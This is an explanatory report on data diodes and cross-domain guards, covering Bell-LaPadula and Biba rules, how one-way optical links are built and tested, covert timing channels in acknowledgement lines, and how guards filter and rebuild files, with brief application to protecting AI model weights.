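# Data Diodes and Cross-Domain Guards for Isolating Sensitive Networks

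## Why sensitive networks are isolated and why they still need links

Data diodes and cross-domain guards control what passes between a sensitive computer network and a less sensitive one. A data diode is a link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. A guard inspects the content of each item sent between the networks and passes on only what its rules allow. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use both to move data into and out of classified networks, and operators of critical infrastructure use them to shield control systems. More recently, people working on AI security have proposed using the same equipment to protect the files that hold trained AI models.

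### Domains, sides and gaps

A security domain is a network or system that one authority runs, under one security policy, at one level of sensitivity. Adam (2024), in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a US Department of Defense briefing, gives NIPRnet, SIPRnet and JWICS as examples. NIPRnet carries unclassified official traffic, SIPRnet carries information up to Secret, and JWICS carries information up to Top Secret. Adam also lists a much smaller domain, the data bus inside a vehicle.

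Classification is only part of what separates one domain from another. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) includes among its examples an "Australian Eyes Only" community within a single classification, and the internet, which has no defined policy and unbounded risk. A domain inside a wider domain is an enclave. An enclave relies on the surrounding network for some of its protection, so an attacker who breaks into that network may get into the enclave too.

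When two domains are linked, the more sensitive one is called the high side and the less sensitive one the low side. The terms are relative, so SIPRnet is the high side when linked to NIPRnet but the low side when linked to JWICS. If both domains have the same classification, the owner of the link treats its own network as the high side and everything else as the low side.

The oldest way to protect a high side is an air gap. The high side has no network connection to anything else, so data moves only when someone carries it across on a disk or a USB stick. Governments adopted air gaps because they could not trust one computer to keep several levels of secret apart. In the 1960s, programmers would fix one hole in an operating system and somebody would find another. Separate machines solved that problem but were inconvenient to use. Paul Karger, who worked for the US Air Force at the time,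 recalled logging off a Confidential system, walking across a yard to another hut, showing a pass to an armed guard and logging on to a Secret system, more than a dozen times a day.

Isolation has since become a greater handicap because more of the work now depends on data from elsewhere. Military and civilian systems exchange fixed-format messages. Classified networks take in bulk data from sensors and other sensitive networks, and central monitoring teams want the logs from every network in one place. Adam adds the need to share information with coalition partners, whose networks belong to other authorities. Even a network that does none of this needs software patches, which come from the internet.

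### Two dangers and two rules

Any path between two domains can let secrets flow down, whether because an insider copies a database or a tired official attaches the wrong file. It can also let malicious content flow up and damage the high side's data or stop its systems working. The Australian Cyber Security Centre separately lists an attack that combines the two, in which someone on the low side sends up malicious software that sends secrets back by the return path. This makes outgoing links hard to judge, because a link that looks harmless while everyone on the high side is honest may let an intruder send secrets out.

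Each danger has a classic rule to go with it. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula worked out the rule for secrecy at the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor to the US Air Force, in 1973. It governs "subjects", which are running programs acting for a user, and "objects", such as files. Write *sl* for the security level of either. The rule then has two halves:

- A subject *s* may read an object *o* only if *sl(o)* ≤ *sl(s)*: no reading up.
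- A subject *s* may write to an object *o* only if *sl(s)* ≤ *sl(o)*: no writing down.

The rule against reading up is the familiar principle of clearances. An official with a Secret clearance may read Secret documents and anything below. The rule against writing down was new, and it seems odd at first because it stops a general with a Top Secret clearance from writing an unclassified memo while working at the Top Secret level. *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, a textbook, explains that people hold Top Secret and Secret knowledge mixed together in their heads, so some Top Secret information may leak into a Secret document. The stronger reason is that a program an official runs in good faith may contain hidden code, a Trojan horse, that reads whatever the official can read and copies it somewhere an outsider can reach. If no program can write below its own level, the hidden code can still read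 a secret but can't copy it to a place an outsider can reach.

Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, turned the rule upside down to deal with corruption instead of leakage. Biba (1977), in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, gave every subject and object an integrity level, *il*, which for an object reflects how much damage an unauthorised change to it could do. His strict rule is the mirror image of the secrecy rule:

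- A subject *s* may read an object *o* only if *il(s)* ≤ *il(o)*: no reading down.
- A subject *s* may write to an object *o* only if *il(o)* ≤ *il(s)*: no writing up.

To prove that this works, suppose information passes from one file to another through a chain of programs, each of which reads one file and writes the next. Each program's integrity level is at most that of the file it reads, and the file it writes has at most the program's level. The level can therefore only stay the same or fall at each step, so information from a low-integrity file can never reach a high-integrity one, however long the chain. Reversing the inequalities proves that, under Bell and LaPadula's rule, secrets never move to a lower level.

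Suppose an administrator downloads a software patch on the unclassified network and needs it on the Secret one. The secrecy rule allows the transfer because the file is moving up. The integrity rule forbids it because the patch came from the internet and has low integrity, so no program on the Secret network's high-integrity servers may read it. If the patch gets across anyway and the administrator wants to send it back down, the integrity rule allows the move but the secrecy rule forbids it, even though the file was on a public website an hour earlier. Both rules depend only on the labels, not on what the file contains.

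Applying both rules with a single scale of labels therefore creates an air gap. Ray (2018) points out in lecture notes from Colorado State University that information then cannot flow between levels in either direction.

The solution is to label secrecy and integrity separately. Biba gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes, which many ordinary programs may read but military logistics would depend on in an emergency. It needs a low secrecy level and a high integrity level. A patch could have the same labels, and both rules would then allow it to go up. But the labels have to come from outside the model, and Biba acknowledges that his rule protects only as well as people assign the levels. Someone or something has to examine a patch before it deserves a high integrity label.

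Transfers to a lower level also need an exception. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) lets "trustworthy subjects" ignore the ban on writing down if someone first shows that they will not cause the leaks the ban is meant to prevent. A guard that releases documents from a Secret network to an unclassified one is in this position. The proof about levels does not cover the guard, so confidence in it has to come from studying and testing the guard itself, which is much messier than proving a theorem.

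A network's purpose determines whether outbound or inbound traffic needs stricter control. An intelligence agency worries mostly about secrets leaking out. A power plant operator may be willing to let temperature readings out but will worry much more about a false command coming in.

### Why carrying data by hand is a poor substitute

With an air gap, a person has to carry every transfer across on a USB stick. This has advantages because the connection lasts for minutes and an attacker on the low side has no standing service to probe between transfers.

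The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that anyone who passes removable media between two systems has "effectively removed or bridged the air gap". A USB stick can carry malware as easily as a patch, and attackers and insiders have crossed air gaps this way in publicly documented cases. Unless the organisation adds its own controls, nothing filters the content, records in detail what crossed, or checks where it came from. A stick that carries a patch into the sensitive network may also carry data out, so a procedure meant only for imports can create an export path.

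Isolation also encourages this, because the more users have to work with outside data, the more sticks they carry and the more likely it becomes that someone in a hurry skips the procedure. Adam lists fewer data spills, fewer malware infections and less data theft through removable media among the reasons to install a permanent, controlled link. The Australian guidance still accepts existing manual procedures as an alternative to buying new equipment, but warns that the risk may be higher if nobody filters the content. It also suggests that organisations first ask whether they could transfer less.

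### Cross-domain solutions

A cross-domain solution is an approved system that controls access or data transfer between security domains. It comes in three types.

An access solution lets a user view several networks from one desk. Usually, the user's keystrokes and mouse movements go to the less sensitive network, an image of its screen comes back, and no files move. According to Adam, this type has the most units in service. The typical accident is a user typing something secret into the wrong window. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns against ever reversing the arrangement for classified systems, so that a machine on the less sensitive network views and controls the more sensitive one. An attacker who compromised that machine could read secrets from its display and inject commands.

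A transfer solution moves files or messages from one domain to another and filters them on the way. Some solutions work in only one direction. For those that work in both, the Australian guidance calls for physically separate upward and downward paths, commonly a pair of diodes with filters suited to each direction, because data moving up has to be checked for malware and data moving down for secrets.

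A multilevel solution keeps data of every level in one system, labels each item, and shows users only what their clearance permits. This is the single trusted computer that nobody could build in the 1960s, and it is still hard to build. When the Australian Cyber Security Centre last revised its guide, in October 2021, Australia had no authorised system of this type.

The rest of this report covers transfer solutions, which usually consist of diodes and guards. These differ from firewalls, the devices that filter traffic at the edge of almost every office network, though newcomers often confuse them. Adam describes a firewall as closing doors that are normally open, and a cross-domain solution as opening doors that are normally closed. A firewall generally joins networks of the same security level and lets many services through. It checks packets, the small units in which networks carry data,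 and commonly forwards the originals. A cross-domain solution performs a protocol break. It ends the network connection on one side, passes on only the data, and starts a new connection on the other side, so an attack hidden in the connection itself cannot cross.

| | What it enforces | By what means | What remains if an attacker takes over its software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data diode | Direction: data can go one way only | Hardware with no path for a signal to return | The direction. The attacker may send anything forward and still gets nothing back through the link |
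| Guard | Content: only items that satisfy the rules may cross | Mostly software that ends the connection, inspects each item and passes on the data | None of the content checks. Any diodes around the guard still limit the direction |
| Firewall | Connections: which machines and services may communicate | Mostly software that filters packets by address, service and protocol | Nothing. The attacker has an ordinary two-way network path |

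The last column follows from where each device's rule is implemented. A guard's rule is in software, so an attacker who rewrites the software can change the rule. Changing a diode's direction would take physical access to the equipment. But a diode doesn't inspect content, so it will carry stolen data as well as legitimate data in the permitted direction. Transfer solutions therefore often combine diodes and guards.

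### What model weights are

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored in ordinary files, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's help.

A developer cannot cancel stolen model weights as it could a stolen password, because the model can run on someone else's machines without any further contact with the developer. The developer may not notice the theft, since copying leaves the original in place. The thief can also duplicate the files before anyone comes looking, so seizing one set of computers would not show that no other copies exist.

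In Bell and LaPadula's terms, the weights belong on the high side and should never move down. But most of a model's users are on the low side, so a program that can read the weights has to continually write data there to serve them.

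## What a data diode guarantees and what it does not

A data diode uses hardware to enforce the one-way flow that the Bell-LaPadula and Biba models enforce with labels. *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode* (Stevens, 1999), a report from Australia's defence research organisation, requires that no data pass against the permitted direction, "either explicitly or covertly". This excludes ordinary messages and any other effect the receiving side could have on what the sending side observes, such as a reply that comes early or late.

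### Building a diode

An ordinary fibre-optic link has two glass fibres, one for each direction, each with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The sensor cannot emit light, so removing one fibre leaves a link that works in only one direction. Curt Nilsen, an engineering manager at a US weapons laboratory, built an early version from a light-emitting diode and a photodetector. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *One-way network link keeps systems secure*, Nilsen was working on arms-control monitoring and wanted to supply unclassified readings to people on both classified and unclassified computers.

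Copper wiring is less suitable for a data diode than optical fibre. In *Building and Breaking the Protection Provided by an Optical Data Diode*, a paper from Australia's nuclear research organisation, Gleeson and Donovan explain that modern network cards can swap their send and receive wires, and nobody can tell by looking whether a given pin only sends. In a two-fibre transceiver, the sending and receiving parts are visibly separate. Stevens rules out equipment that sends and receives through a single fibre, because one component does both.

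Removing a fibre creates a practical problem, because most network equipment will not transmit unless it detects light coming in. Stevens solved this with a third transceiver whose only job was to shine light at the sender. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, used a cheaper part, a splitter, which divides the light from one fibre between two others. They built their diode as follows:

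1. They connected each of two computers by an ordinary network cable to a media converter, a small box that turns electrical signals into light and back. Each converter has one port that transmits light and one that receives it.
2. They ran a fibre from the sending converter's transmit port to the splitter's input.
3. They connected one of the splitter's outputs to the receiving converter's receive port. This fibre carries the data.
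4. They looped the other output back to the sending converter's own receive port. Without this loop, the automatic negotiation that brings up an Ethernet link fails and no data flows.
5. They covered the receiving converter's transmit port with electrical tape.

The parts cost about $70 in spring 2025. Some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000, though they work on much the same principle. BAE Systems describes its diode as a simple one-way optical repeater. It weighs one kilogram and comes in versions for 100 megabits, 1 gigabit and 10 gigabits per second. BAE also supplies the software for the servers on either side. Even if a $70 diode works, an official might not accept it on a classified network.

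Stevens says that to confirm a diode protects the secrets on its receiving side, an inspector must check that no fibre runs from the receiver's transmit port to the sender's receive port, and that nobody has replaced the receiver's light sensor with a part that can also transmit. If both are true, nothing else in the system needs to be trusted, because no light travels backwards even if the computers on both sides are full of malicious software. The inspection is valid only while nobody touches the equipment, so Stevens says a diode usually needs physical protection.

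### Why ordinary connections fail without replies

Most network protocols depend on replies. Even at the lowest level, the converters need returning light before they bring up the link. A computer on a local network also finds another machine's hardware address by broadcasting a request and waiting for a reply. No reply can come back through a diode, so Story and den Besten entered the address by hand.

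The largest difficulty is TCP, the protocol behind most web, email and file transfers. A TCP connection opens with an exchange of three messages, two from the client and one from the server. The receiver then acknowledges data as it arrives, and the sender repeats anything that is not acknowledged. The opening exchange cannot finish across a diode, so the sender never transmits any data. Diodes use a simpler protocol, UDP, in which the sender transmits each packet without waiting for a reply.

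Few organisations can rewrite all their applications to use UDP, so they put a proxy on each side. Chan and Zhou (2022), in *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid*, describe how this works for the control systems of power grids:

1. A field device opens what looks like a normal TCP connection. The proxy on the sending side imitates the server, completes the opening exchange and acknowledges each message.
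2. The proxy passes the messages to a "protocol breaker", which wraps them in one-way packets and may add encryption and error correction.
3. On the receiving side, more software unwraps the messages. A second proxy imitates the client and opens a new TCP connection to the real destination.
4. The destination's replies go as far as the second proxy and stop there.

This is the protocol break described in the previous section, and a diode makes it unavoidable because no connection can span the gap. *Secure Data Sharing Over High Threat Networks*, a page by the manufacturer Owl Cyber Defense, notes the further benefit that the receiving side never receives the sender's hardware addresses. However, a malicious document still crosses the diode intact.

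Story and den Besten give an example for factory sensors that report through MQTT, a common messaging protocol. On the factory network, a short program subscribes to every message and writes each one as a line of text. The diode carries the text to the office network, where the same program in reverse publishes the messages to a second MQTT server. Office staff can read the sensor data with ordinary tools, but nothing they do can reach the factory through the diode.

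The sender's acknowledgement comes from the proxy on its own side of the diode, so the sending application records a message as delivered even if the message is then lost crossing the diode.

### Making up for the missing replies

The simplest remedy is to send everything twice. Nilsen's patent, *Method for transferring data from an unsecured computer to a secured computer*, describes a system that does this and sets off a warning on the secure side if both copies contain errors. Repetition halves the link's useful capacity.

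Error-correcting codes can do the same job with less extra data. Suppose the sender transmits two packets and then a third that combines them bit by bit, with a 1 wherever the two differ. If any one of the three is lost, the receiver can reconstruct it from the other two. More elaborate codes extend this to larger groups. UDPcast, a free program for one-way transfers, can add 32 repair packets to every 128 packets of data. This means sending 25% more, but the receiver can lose up to 32 of the 160 packets and still rebuild the data.

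A checksum is a short number computed from the data. If the receiver computes a different number from the one the sender supplied, something changed in transit. Gleeson and Donovan note that a mismatch normally prompts a request to resend, which a diode makes impossible, so a checksum doesn't make the transfer more reliable. It does stop the receiver from treating a damaged file as a good one.

Stevens's prototype also gave each message a serial number, which let software on the high side list any missing messages. Someone then had to pass that list back to the low side by non-electronic means, because sending it electronically would have created a path for data to leave the high side. Even a paper list could leak a little information if malicious software on the high side chose which messages to report as missing.

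### How reliable the transfers are

Story and den Besten investigated why packets go missing on a direct link between two machines, and which free software handles the loss best. They connected two small Linux computers with their diode. For each setting of each program, they sent 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) of random data 10,000 times and compared checksums of the sent and received data. They also wrote a minimal test program, with a core of 44 lines, to record exactly which packets disappeared, and repeated part of the work on Mac minis.

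In the Linux tests of that program, 99.99% of the lost packets had crossed the diode safely but were lost because the receiving program collected them too slowly. An operating system keeps incoming packets in a buffer until a program collects them, and it discards new ones when the buffer is full. Of 400,000 transfers, 18,484 failed, and the buffer overflowed in all but eight of the failures. The remaining losses, about one packet in 50 million, came from deeper in the operating system or from the hardware.

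Losses also came in clusters, so a repair packet sent right next to the data it protects is likely to be lost with it. The two should be sent some distance apart.

Stevens had recommended slowing the sender down if the receiver could not keep up. Story and den Besten found that this sometimes caused more transfers to fail. When their test program used one thread to collect packets and write the data, 99.61% of transfers succeeded at full speed but only 32.62% at 500 megabits per second. When a second thread wrote the data, slowing down helped, and every transfer at 500 megabits per second succeeded.

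They then tested four complete programs on Linux. Netcat is a general networking tool with no protection against loss. UDPcast and lidi, which comes from France's national cybersecurity agency, both use error-correcting codes. Pydiode, the researchers' own program, sends data in chunks of 100 packets and by default sends each chunk twice.

| Program | A less reliable setting | Fastest setting with no failures in 10,000 | Average time for 1 gigabit |
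|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | No relevant options: 93.89% succeeded | None | n/a |
| UDPcast | Full speed, no error correction: 78.79% | 32 repair packets per 128, at 750 megabits per second | 3.98 seconds |
| lidi | Default, 2% repair data: 99.29% | 50% repair data, full speed | 1.61 seconds |
| pydiode | Full speed, each chunk sent once: 99.62% | Full speed, each chunk sent twice | 2.35 seconds |

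Lidi was the fastest, but it relies on about 887,000 lines of third-party code, while pydiode is 1,887 lines in total and needs only Python's standard library. The amount of code matters on an inward diode because the receiving program has to process whatever the low side sends, including data an attacker has crafted to exploit a bug in that program.

Zero failures in 10,000 attempts is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. Story and den Besten did not test Windows, and they could not compare their results with commercial products because vendors publish no reliability figures. In longer runs with pydiode, the Mac minis crashed after 35, 48 and 71 hours, apparently because of a fault in Apple's operating system.

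### Sending a terabyte of weights

Suppose an AI developer wants to bring 1 terabyte of model weights into an isolated network through an inward diode at 500 megabits per second. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so the transfer takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ (5 × 10⁸) = 16,000 seconds,

or about 4.4 hours. Sending everything twice takes 8.9 hours. Real transfers would be somewhat slower. At that setting pydiode averaged 2.54 seconds per gigabit instead of the theoretical 2, which would make it 5.6 hours for one copy and 11.2 for two. A 10-gigabit link running at its full rate would need 13 minutes for one copy.

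A terabyte is also 8,000 times the size of each test transfer. At the highest failure rate consistent with the tests, 3 in every 10,000 gigabits, the developer should expect two or three damaged gigabits in a file that size. It would be sensible to split the file into pieces, give each its own checksum and resend any that are damaged.

The same calculation applies to a diode that carries data out of the network. A thief who controlled the sending machine could get the weights out in 4.4 hours unless another device limited the flow of data.

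### Which way the diode points

An inward diode protects secrecy by letting data pass only from the low side to the high side. Malicious software on the high side cannot send secrets back through that link, even if it finds all of them. But Stevens warns that imported programs, or documents with malicious macros, could destroy or alter data on the high side or overload its systems. He suggests adding filters and virus checkers but says they cannot give the same level of assurance as the diode. An inward diode could keep model weights on the high side, but it would also stop the model's answers from leaving.

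An outward diode protects the integrity of a sensitive network by letting data flow out to a less protected network but not back. Chan and Zhou recommend it for old power-grid equipment, much of which obeys any correctly formatted command without checking who sent it. The grid's readings go out to analysts, but a hacker on the analysts' network can't send a false command back through the diode. Analysts who want something changed have to tell the operators in person or by phone. Gleeson and Donovan describe the same arrangement at Australia's OPAL research reactor, where scientists running neutron experiments need live readings from the control system but must not be able to affect it.

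An outward diode does not keep the sending network's data secret, because whoever controls the sending side decides what goes out. The GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, advises government bodies to monitor the volume of data crossing a diode, because a sudden change may indicate malicious activity. Such monitoring would detect a bulk theft more readily than a slow one.

In either orientation, the guarantee covers only the diode's link, not the network around it. On Story and den Besten's test bench, an ordinary Ethernet cable also joined the two computers so that one could control the other during the experiments. The computers were therefore not isolated from each other, even though the diode worked as intended. Gleeson and Donovan demonstrated a more worrying case by building a small hidden device that let an outsider send commands into a protected network. An air-gapped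 network would have been equally vulnerable to this device, but the outward diode also gave the intruder a fast, permanent channel for the results.

### Devices that resemble a diode

A firewall set to allow traffic in one direction does not meet the definition of a data diode, though administrators sometimes treat it as one. The firewall's rule usually controls only which side may open a connection. Once a connection is open, TCP acknowledgements and the other side's data come back through it. A stricter rule could drop every returning packet, but software would still enforce it, and Stevens pointed in 1999 to the long public lists of firewall bugs.

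Adding a return line that carries only acknowledgements would solve a diode's reliability problem. Acknowledgements contain no secrets, but an intruder can leak secrets through their timing. *Covert Channel Elimination Protocols*, a University of Arizona report by Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues, gives the example of an intruder on the high side who acknowledges one packet at once to signal a 0 and waits half a second before acknowledging another to signal a 1. An accomplice on the low side can read the signal just by timing the acknowledgements.

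Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, worked out how much such a line can leak. Let θ be the shortest time in which the high side can produce an acknowledgement, and suppose it signals 0 with a delay of θ and 1 with a delay of 2θ. Let *N(t)* be the number of different messages that take exactly time *t* to send. Every message ends in either a 0 or a 1, so

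*N(t)* = *N(t* − θ*)* + *N(t* − 2θ*)*.

This is the rule behind the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.618 at each step. The base-2 logarithm of 1.618 is 0.69, so the line leaks 0.69 bits in every interval θ. Allowing more and longer delays raises the leak towards 1 bit per interval. If θ is a millisecond, the limit is 1,000 bits per second.

In practice, noise reduces the leak. Ogurtsov and colleagues built a gateway that stored messages in a buffer and let only acknowledgements return. They estimated the leak at about 33 bits per second on 66-megahertz computers. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in eight seconds, but a terabyte of weights would take more than 7,000 years. Adding an acknowledgement line removes a diode's guarantee, and how much this matters depends on the size of the secret.

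Kang and Moskowitz, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, designed the Network Pump to keep the acknowledgements while limiting what they could reveal. The Pump sits between the two sides, buffers each message from the low side, and sends the acknowledgement itself after a random delay. The average delay follows the high side's average response time over its last several messages, so the low side settles to a pace the high side can manage. An intruder trying to send a signal has to shift that average, which takes many messages, and the random delays make the shift harder to detect. Kang and Moskowitz calculated that the leak would be less than 1/*n* of that from an ordinary acknowledgement line, where *n* is the number of messages the buffer can hold.

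Ogurtsov and colleagues objected that this figure came from examining three ways of exploiting the Pump, and that a cleverer method might leak more. Their alternative, the Quantized Pump, is easier to analyse. Every *T* seconds, its high half sends its low half one bit, which means either "acknowledge faster" or "acknowledge slower". Nothing else flows down, so the leak cannot exceed 1/*T* bits per second as long as the two halves share no hardware that could carry another signal.

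A later analysis, *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* (2011), found that the original Pump's leak depends on whether its random delays have a maximum. Without one, an intruder can only ever get a finite number of bits through, but with one, the leak continues indefinitely at some rate above zero. Kang and Moskowitz had conceded that a working Pump would need a maximum, since otherwise an acknowledgement might never come. So a real Pump limits the leak but doesn't stop it. It also relies on trusted software to send only acknowledgements down. Stevens describes the data diode as the extreme case of the Pump, in which the return line has no capacity. Chan and Zhou think it highly uncertain that a diode with an added reverse channel would keep its advantages over a firewall.

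Two diodes that point in opposite directions guarantee neither secrecy nor integrity as a pair, even though each one fully meets the definition and guarantees the direction of its own link. The two networks have a path each way, so an intruder can send commands in through one diode and receive secrets through the other. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a manufacturer's brochure, shows this arrangement, with the separate import and export paths that the Australian guidance calls for, and Owl Cyber Defense sells a similar one.

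A pair of diodes facing opposite ways is still better than a two-way cable if each path has its own filter. Suppose an attacker sends up a file that takes over the import filter. The attacker can then push anything into the high side, but the import filter sits behind a diode and can't send anything back down. To get a secret out, the attacker also has to reach the export path from inside and get the secret past a second filter. With a two-way cable and a single filter, taking over that filter would be enough to get the secret out.

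This advantage disappears if one computer runs both filters, because whoever takes over that computer controls both paths. Designers can also weaken it by accident if they let the import software return acknowledgements through the outward diode. The two diodes then act like a single diode with an acknowledgement line, and the timing of the acknowledgements can leak secrets even if the export filter inspects every file correctly.

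## How a guard decides what may cross

A diode carries whatever enters it, so a guard has to do any content checks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a guard as a network proxy with security filtering. A product sold as a guard may lack some of what a complete cross-domain solution needs.

### From human reviewers to automatic rules

Early guards left the decision to a person. In the late 1970s, the ACCAT Guard linked US military computers at two security levels over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Logicon's *FORSCOM Security Monitor (FSM) Computer Program Development Specification* (1981), a contractor's design for a successor, describes how the original worked. Users could send mail to the other side or query its computers. They could write queries in plain English, which the guard's staff translated into a form the computer accepted. A Security Watch Officer read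 everything due to leave the high side and decided whether to release it.

After a first round of tests, Logicon wanted to reduce the officer's workload and speed up the system. The successor system was to connect users at less sensitive sites to a Top Secret command computer at US Army Forces Command. The guard automatically passed a standard prompt from that computer if it exactly matched one expected at that point in the dialogue. Anything variable, such as a message from one person to another, went to a human screener, who read it one screen at a time, approved it and then confirmed the approval. The software released variable content only after the screener had seen all of it. Logicon thought automatic release would require limits on what low-side users could do, so the guard also blocked any command outside an approved set.

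By the 1990s, guards could release ordinary mail without a reviewer. *Constructing a High Assurance Mail Guard* (Smith, 1994) describes one that passed email between Secret and unclassified networks. Each site chose its own filters, which could compare the sender and recipients with a list, look for a line of text stating the message's classification, check the types of attached files, or verify a digital signature. The checks added little delay. An average message took 35 seconds to arrive with no filters and 44 seconds with signature checking.

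Smith acknowledges that such a guard usually relies on information from ordinary commercial computers. A classification line in a message proves little, because malicious software on an officer's computer could insert it as easily as the officer could. Smith suggests requiring a signature on larger and less controlled networks, because it is stronger evidence of who sent the message and whether anyone altered it on the way.

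### One message's path through a guard

The US standards institute NIST lists the functions a guard may need in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Entry AC-4, on controlling the flow of information, has 32 numbered enhancements, most of which concern cross-domain solutions. Two of the 32 have been withdrawn.

Suppose a supply officer on a Secret network emails an unclassified parts order, with a spreadsheet attached, to a contractor on an unclassified network. A guard that follows the NIST catalogue and the Australian guidance would handle the message roughly as follows:

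1. **End the connection.** The guard accepts the message as if it were the contractor's mail server, confirms which user and system sent it, and closes the connection. None of the original network packets go any further.
2. **Extract the payload.** It separates the message into parts that need different rules: sender, recipient, label, text and attachment. It unpacks any files inside other files and treats each one individually. If a part is encrypted, the guard has to decrypt it or block it.
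3. **Check the format.** The attachment's name ends in ".xlsx", but anyone can rename a file. The guard checks whether the contents follow the specification for a spreadsheet and stay within limits on size and structure.
4. **Check the content.** It compares the sender, recipient and label with the release rules, and searches the text for forbidden words and the attachment for known malware.
5. **Rebuild the file.** It writes a new spreadsheet containing only the permitted elements and discards the original.
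6. **Ask a person, if necessary.** If the rules cannot settle whether the contractor may see a paragraph, a reviewer decides.
7. **Relabel the message.** Everything on a Secret network counts as Secret by default, so the guard has to mark the approved copy as Unclassified. This is called regrading, and it is the exception to the ban on writing down that Bell and LaPadula's model needed.
8. **Send it on.** The guard opens a new connection to the contractor's real mail server and delivers the copy.
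9. **Log the result.** It records which filters ran on this message and what each one found or changed, so that an investigator can later reconstruct the decision.

The order of checking and rebuilding a file varies. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends checking a file against its schema, the formal description of what it may contain, after rebuilding it, so that the check applies to the version that will cross. Running a format check both before and after rebuilding is also reasonable, since the first check keeps obviously invalid files away from the rebuilding software.

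A guard also needs a rule for when a filter fails. NIST distinguishes a file that breaks the rules from a filter that crashes or stops before finishing. Neither result shows that the file is safe, so the guard should hold the file in both cases. The Australian guidance adds that after a failed transfer, low-side users should not receive any security-related feedback, which an attacker could use to work out the rules by trial and error.

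### Three ways to filter

The strictest filters list what may pass and block everything else. NIST's fourteenth enhancement specifies "fully enumerated formats", in which the rules spell out every permitted structure and value. A field might accept only letters and digits, up to a maximum length. A good format can also make an unsafe command impossible to write. *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance*, from the one-way gateway manufacturer Waterfall Security, gives the example of an AI system that sends settings to a factory. If it sends a temperature of 352 °C, somebody has to know whether that is safe for the machine. If the format instead gives the temperature as a percentage of the machine's safe range, the guard only has to check that the number lies between 0 and 100.

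Other filters look for known bad content. For exports, a "dirty word" filter searches for terms such as code names and classification markings. For imports, an antivirus program compares files with signatures of known malware. These filters are easy to add to an existing system and catch honest mistakes, such as an officer attaching the wrong document. But a word filter misses paraphrased secrets, and a signature cannot match malware that nobody has catalogued. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that a dirty word filter alone will not stop deliberate theft.

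Content disarm and reconstruction can remove malware without recognising it. The filter takes a file apart, drops every element that does not conform to the file type's specification or the site's policy, and builds a new file from the rest. For example, if the policy forbids macros, which are small programs that run when a reader opens a document, the filter copies a report's text and tables into a new document without the macro, even if no antivirus company has ever seen that macro. A more drastic version converts the report into another format, keeping the information a reader needs but almost none of the original bytes. According to the Australian guidance, this is more effective than trying to detect malware, and NIST calls conversion to a normal form one of the most effective mechanisms against both malicious attacks and "large classes of data exfiltration".

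Reconstruction can remove macros that a legitimate spreadsheet needs, and it can reduce a picture's quality. It also invalidates digital signatures, because a signature covers the exact bytes of the original. The guard therefore has to verify the author's signature before rebuilding the file and then authenticate the new copy, perhaps with its own signature.

The rebuilding software is also exposed to attack, because it has to read a hostile file to take it apart, and a bug in the reading code may let an attacker take control of the filter. The Australian guidance advises resetting filters for complex data between sessions so that a successful attack does not persist. After the rebuild, a separate, simpler program can check the file, since its format should be much narrower than the original's.

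### When a person has to decide

Software can tell whether a message contains the name of an operation, but it is much less reliable at detecting whether a seemingly harmless paragraph about fuel deliveries reveals where the operation will take place. NIST allows human review instead of, or in addition to, the filters where a fully automated decision is not possible.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that human reviewers are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and that they get worse as documents become longer or more frequent. A file can contain material that doesn't appear on the screen, such as its editing history and details about its author, so the guard has to reveal or remove this material before the reviewer approves anything. Reviewers also need to know the subject well enough to recognise what is sensitive.

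The volume of traffic matters too. If 600 messages a day need review and each takes two minutes, the reading takes 20 hours, a full working day for about three people. If rules can settle 90% of the messages, two hours of reading remain, and the reviewers can spend longer on the difficult ones. Logicon's automatic prompts served the same purpose in 1981.

### Making the filters impossible to avoid

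A filter is useless if a file can bypass it. The patent *Fragmented cross-domain solution* sets out four design rules under the acronym RAIN: redundant, always invoked, independent implementations and non-bypassable.

Redundant filters keep a bad file out when one of them fails, but only if the filters are independent. NIST gives the example of two filters for JPEG pictures that use different vendors' software libraries. Suppose each misses one malicious picture in 100. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same picture only once in 10,000. If both use the same library, a picture that exploits a bug in one will probably exploit it in the other, and the rate stays near one in 100. These figures are only an illustration, because attackers design their files to get through, but an attacker facing two independent filters has to get a single file past both.

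"Always invoked" means that every item goes through the filters every time, even if it comes from a trusted sender who just sent something similar. "Non-bypassable" means that there is no other route. NIST recommends arranging the filters for a given data type in a single line, since parallel branches could let a file skip one. A separate program, the orchestration engine, can confirm that all the filters finished and ran in the right order.

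Smith's mail guard enforced the order through its operating system, using a technique called type enforcement. Each program could use only particular types of data. The mail software on the Secret side could put messages only into a queue for the filters, and the mail software on the unclassified side could collect only messages that the filters had approved. Both were off-the-shelf programs that might contain bugs, but neither could pass a message directly to the other. Smith calls this an "assured pipeline" and says it gives confidence that the tests always run, "regardless of how strong or weak the tests themselves might be".

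Diodes can enforce the same order in hardware. Fortra's *Cross Domain Gateway Filters* describes a commercial design for imports in which data enters through a one-way gateway and passes through a filter and an independent verification service. The data then crosses a firewall to a second filter and a second verification service, and leaves through another one-way gateway. The Australian Cyber Security Centre calls a zone between two diodes a "diode sandwich".

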